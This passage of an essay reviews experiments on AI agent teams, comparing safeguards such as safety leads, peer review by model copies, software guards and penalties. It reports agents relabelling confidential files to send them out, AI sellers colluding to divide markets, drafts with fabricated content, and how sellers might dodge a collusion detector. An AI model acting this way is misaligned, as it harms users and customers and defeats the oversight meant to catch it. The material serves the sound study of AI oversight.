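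The sepsis score counts only the cases caught, so a program can get a perfect score by treating every patient, even though that costs $4,000 each, four times the budget. Mythos teams with a lead caught about 19 points more cases than a single Mythos agent, but some of that gain may come from treating more people rather than choosing them better. The experiment is good evidence that a lead changes which goal a team puts first, but weaker evidence that the team writes a better program.

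The lead and the specification seem to work in different ways. Teams with a lead tested the whole program, found harm and tried to repair it about as often as single agents did. These behaviours account for 76% of the lead's gain on the sepsis task, though, as noted earlier, nobody assigned them at random. They account for only 6% of the specification's gain. The specification didn't make coders test more, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made them more cautious within their own modules. That would help explain why the two work best together.

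Having the authority to fix a problem appears to matter as well as noticing it. In another version of the team, any coder who noticed a safety problem had to report it to the manager, who decided what to do but couldn't edit the files. This didn't reliably help. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a benchmark that tests one model while keeping the rest of its team fixed, similarly found that many failures come after the model has named the problem.

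In the consultancy, the equivalent of the safety lead was an ethics lead who worked outside the usual chain of delegation and had explicit authority over the team. The *Challenger* commission wanted a similar arrangement for NASA's safety staff. With Opus 4.1, an ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's, and adding the specification raised it further. All of these teams ran on Claude models, so it is not yet known whether the same remedies help teams built on other companies' models.

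### Why review by a copy is not an audit

Srinivasan and colleagues also tried peer review. In one arrangement each coder had a separate reviewer, in another the coders reviewed one another, and in a third the manager reviewed everything. They ran each arrangement both with ordinary instructions and with instructions to test how a module affected the safety of the whole system. None of the six versions reliably brought a team back to single-agent behaviour.

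One possible reason is that the reviewers were copies of the coders. Suppose a model can spot 80 of 100 possible faults, and a coder running on that model fixes those 80 before handing in its work. The reviewer sees only the remaining 20. If it has exactly the same blind spots, it will find none of them, even though it would catch 80 of the original 100. A different model that also catches 80%, but whose misses are unrelated to the coder's, would find about 16 of the 20. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because their contexts differ and their answers vary from run to run.

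Shared blind spots can't fully explain why review failed in these teams, because the safety lead was also a copy, and it could detect the failures when it was responsible for the whole program and free to repair it. A reviewer could only approve one module or send it back, and the fault in a sepsis program may not lie in any one module. Review therefore probably failed as much because of the reviewer's role as because of its training.

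An independent audit differs from this kind of review. Under Gujarat's reformed system, auditors took their own measurements, didn't depend on the factory for their pay, and reported to a regulator that could act. An AI reviewer isn't paid, so it mostly avoids the conflict of interest that spoiled the old Gujarat audits. But it usually works from the coder's files and tests, much as NASA's safety staff worked from the engineers' data. Studies of self-preference also found that some graders favour their own model's work, so a copy may be biased even without a fee.

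The researchers did their own scoring on patient records that the agents had never seen, which was closer to an audit than the review inside the teams. A developer could do the same before using a program, by having a different company's model or a person choose the test cases. The checker doesn't have to be cleverer than the coders, but someone has to decide beforehand what counts as failure.

### Limits built into the software

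Waites instead controlled what each agent could read. In his document-writing system, one agent composes a draft from source documents. A second compares the draft with the sources and rejects it if any claim lacks support. A third, which can't retrieve the sources, sees only the draft and the assignment, and scores the draft out of 100 for completeness and clarity. Drafts that score below 85 go back for revision. The human counterparts are blind peer review and the separation of duties, under which the person who prepares a payment can't also approve it.

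Across 474 writing tasks, the second agent checked 733 documents and labelled 381 (52%) as containing fabrication. In one task, the system was supposed to summarize a body of research, but its only source was a search transcript with titles, authors and snippets. The first draft contained invented themes. After several rejections, the composing agent refused to make up a synthesis and suggested other ways to proceed, which earned it a score of 85.

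It is hard to say how much of this the separation achieved. A checker that tossed a coin would produce the same nearly even split between accepted and rejected drafts that Waites takes as a sign of real quality control. No panel of experts checked the checker's verdicts. "Fabrication" is also a broad label. The checker rejected six drafts in a row about the system itself because the documentation didn't support them, although some of the features they described existed.

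Waites also reports that scores rose by about 25 points between the first and last drafts of the 98 tasks with full scores. Some of that rise is built in, since the system keeps revising until the score reaches 85. Separating writing from checking proved practical and cheap, at about $0.29 per completed task, and it caught at least some invented content. But a person supervised the work throughout, and there was no control group, such as a single agent that wrote and checked its own drafts, so it is still unknown whether the separation catches more than a simpler arrangement would.

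Abdullah X has better evidence on limits enforced by software, because he compared two of them on identical tasks. In his experiment with confidential files, one guard blocked a transfer if the file's current label forbade it. The other checked the original restriction and any official approval since. An agent could change the label through ordinary steps, and with the first guard it sometimes did so and then sent the file out. That guard let through 22 violations in 384 episodes, 18 of them by one model, DeepSeek V3.2. The second guard let through none. It blocked a forbidden attempt in 51 episodes, and in 44 of those the agent then finished the task properly.

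A guard is only as reliable as the record it uses, as Chicago's schools found when teachers had charge of the answer sheets. The number of recoveries is also encouraging. Checks that can stop work tend to slow it down, as Punjab's accounting office did, but this one refused a single action and left the agent free to try another. It could do this with little effort because the rule was precise enough for a program to apply. A program can check whether a file may leave an organization much more easily than whether a hospital is treating the right patients.

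### Rules with and without penalties

Laws against price-fixing rely on penalties, since firms that profit from collusion won't stop just because they're asked to. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in an experimental companion to *Institutional AI*, tested this reasoning on AI sellers that could divide a market between them.

Two sellers can earn more by dividing a market than by competing in it. Suppose both offer the same two products, production costs nothing, and the price of each product is 12 minus the number of units sold. If they compete, each sells 4 units of each product at a price of 4 and earns 32. If each takes one product for itself, it sells 6 units at a price of 6 and earns 36, while customers pay 50% more. Fining each seller more than 4 per round would remove the gain, but the fine has to be more than 8 if the authorities notice only half the time.

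In the experiment, a public rulebook listed the penalties and the ways to return to good standing. One program looked for signs of collusion in the market results, and another applied the penalties and kept a permanent log. Neither program changed the sellers' decisions directly. The researchers ran 90 markets with no rules, 90 with a written ban and 90 with penalties, using six combinations of models. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the markets without rules and 5.6% of those with penalties. The written ban produced no reliable improvement.

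This is a large effect, and the comparison with the written ban suggests that the sellers were responding to the penalties and not just to being told that collusion was wrong. However, the system looked for collusion in the same kind of market data that the researchers used to measure it. Sellers might learn to avoid the patterns it looks for and still keep prices high, much as officials in Java turned to hiring relatives when auditors were watching the accounts. The prices customers pay would be a useful separate check.

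A written rule worked much better for Abdullah X. His short rule about confidential files prevented only some violations. When he used a detailed rule, which explained that changing a file's form doesn't lift the restriction, his agents neither committed nor attempted any violations in 384 episodes.

The two results may be compatible. Abdullah X's rule forbade a definite act, and agents lost very little by asking for approval. Obeying the ban on collusion meant giving up profit in every round, and sellers can divide a market without any single act that is obviously forbidden. Written rules may therefore be enough when it is clear how to obey them and agents lose little by obeying, while penalties are necessary otherwise. This is only a plausible guess, because the experiments also used different tasks and wording.

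### Leaders, priorities and unread messages

Paliskara and colleagues tested remedies for teams of agents that each work for a different user, and the best remedy varied by setting.

Where researchers shared a computing budget, the teams needed someone to set priorities. Adding a team lead with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size, whether the lead held all the controls or could only advise. When the lead was instructed to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than a single agent serving everyone, but teams of sixteen did not.

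In the similar setting where agents merged software changes before a deadline, the two Claude models' teams achieved 81% and 78% of the best possible value. They reached 97% when everyone knew the order of priority and a lead began by dropping the last change on the list, though this result rests on only 15 runs per model. Most of the improvement came from the ranked list, and the lead was unnecessary. Opus 5 agents did about as well when they only knew the order, and so did Sonnet 5 agents that knew the order and had instructions to drop the last change.

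Having a lead agent did not help with group meals and trips, where agents often placed an order before reading a colleague's message. Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed team runs under different conditions.

| Condition | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

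The figures are the share of second attempts that honoured the user's special request. The row with no change serves as a baseline, because many failures are partly bad luck and would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Without it, a lead would have seemed to fix nearly half of the failed Opus 5 runs. The check on unread messages did help, and it is like an office form that nobody can submit until they have opened the whole file.

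At the clinic, stricter instructions alone made the teams of agents more successful. The agents had to find urgent patients a same-day visit rather than any alternative, act on information that came from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. Both did better than single agents, though the single agents don't seem to have had the new instructions.

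What happened to Balchen is a reason to worry about the success of that first instruction. The researchers had designed the test cases so that a same-day visit was the right answer. In a real clinic, some callers need an ambulance, and an agent forbidden to suggest any alternative would fail them. Testing whether the rule had displaced its purpose would require including a few patients whom the rule doesn't fit.

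Letting agents talk more has a poor record. Opus 5 teams at the clinic did better when they couldn't message one another (81.0%, versus 69.5% when they could), although they still shared patient notes and a calendar. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a messaging tool didn't change the scores of two stronger models' teams, but it lowered those of the weakest model's teams by 4.4 to 7.1 points. Most messages were progress reports to a lead that would receive the results anyway. The study measured performance, not alignment, but its findings are consistent with the weak results of the group chat in the sepsis teams.

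Letting agents talk to each other seems more useful when their tasks are independent. *Anthropic曝光多Agent隐患！放一起乱成一锅粥了* (一水, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in software, while agents working separately found 21. The two groups used different amounts of computing and searched different areas, so the ratio means little. An agent that misses a flaw doesn't interfere with anyone else's search. When the tasks depended on one another, even an appointed "AI CEO" couldn't keep order. This is a reason not to expect too much of the safety lead, whose successes come from teams of nine to twelve agents.

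### Better models and reasons for the rules

An organization can also try to hire better people. The nearest equivalent in an AI team is switching to a newer model, which looked promising for a while. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents largely closed on two of their three kinds of task. Vaughan (2026), in *Multi-Agent Alignment Degradation*, notes that Opus 4.5 had received training aimed at safe behaviour in agentic work. That training may be why the gap narrowed, but the models differ in many other ways.

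The improvement didn't last in later models. On the sepsis task, the basic teams of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview again fell far behind a single agent. The two studies used different versions of that task, so this may not be a real reversal. Still, a developer can't assume that the next model will make a team safe.

Training can also teach a model why its rules exist. Merton's clerk applied the residence rule without asking what it was for, and professional education is partly meant to prevent this. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared training on examples of good behaviour with training on the principles behind it. Examples alone were often not enough. Models improved more when they learned to explain why some actions were better than others, or read fuller descriptions of Claude's character. Stories about AIs behaving admirably and conversations in which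 Claude advised someone facing a dilemma also helped, even though they were very unlike the tests.

This matters for goal displacement because rules cause harm in cases nobody foresaw, and a model that has learned only from examples has little to guide it in those cases. But the evidence conflicts. Khursheed and colleagues found that adding reasons to a model's constitution made little difference once training began to reward cheating. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Perhaps reasons help a model in unfamiliar situations but don't outweigh a reward for acting against them.

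It is also unclear how much this training would help a team. The sepsis coders already knew the most important reason for the safety target, that a missed case was fatal, but many of them did not believe that acting on it was their job.

### Safeguards that remain untested

Several of the best-supported human safeguards don't yet seem to have been properly tested in AI teams. One is the full Gujarat arrangement of assigned auditors, surprise rechecks and pay for accuracy. Developers could assign reviewers at random and recheck a fifth of their verdicts. A reviewer that exists for one task has no future income at stake, so the recheck results would have to affect its training or determine which model gets the job next time. The safeguard would then work by selecting accurate reviewers rather than by giving each one a reason to be careful.

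Another safeguard is rotation, such as replacing a reviewer with a fresh copy halfway through a project. This would be easy, but the fresh copy might inherit its predecessor's mistakes along with its notes, as several models did in the stock-trading experiments. A useful test would compare successors that receive the old notes with successors that receive only the original assignment and the current state of the work.

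Researchers could also look for harm caused by safeguards, as economists did in Punjab and Brazil. The AI experiments mostly count violations and missed cases, but a team can reduce violations by refusing difficult work and missed cases by treating everybody. Abdullah X's count of tasks completed within the rules is a good model for other studies because it would show when a safeguard prevents violations by stopping agents from doing any work.

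The largest gap is that the sepsis experiments did not test a safety lead whose goals differed from those of the coders. A lead that can change any file, and that everyone else trusts to judge the whole program, has much of the control and information that let Michels's party officials entrench themselves. This did no harm in the experiments because the lead and the coders had the same model and the same goals. To test the lead as a safeguard against capture, researchers could secretly give it its own objective, such as favouring one supplier's drug, and see whether the other agents notice and whether they can remove the lead. None of the teams in these experiments had a replacement ready to take over, as the printers' union did with its second party.
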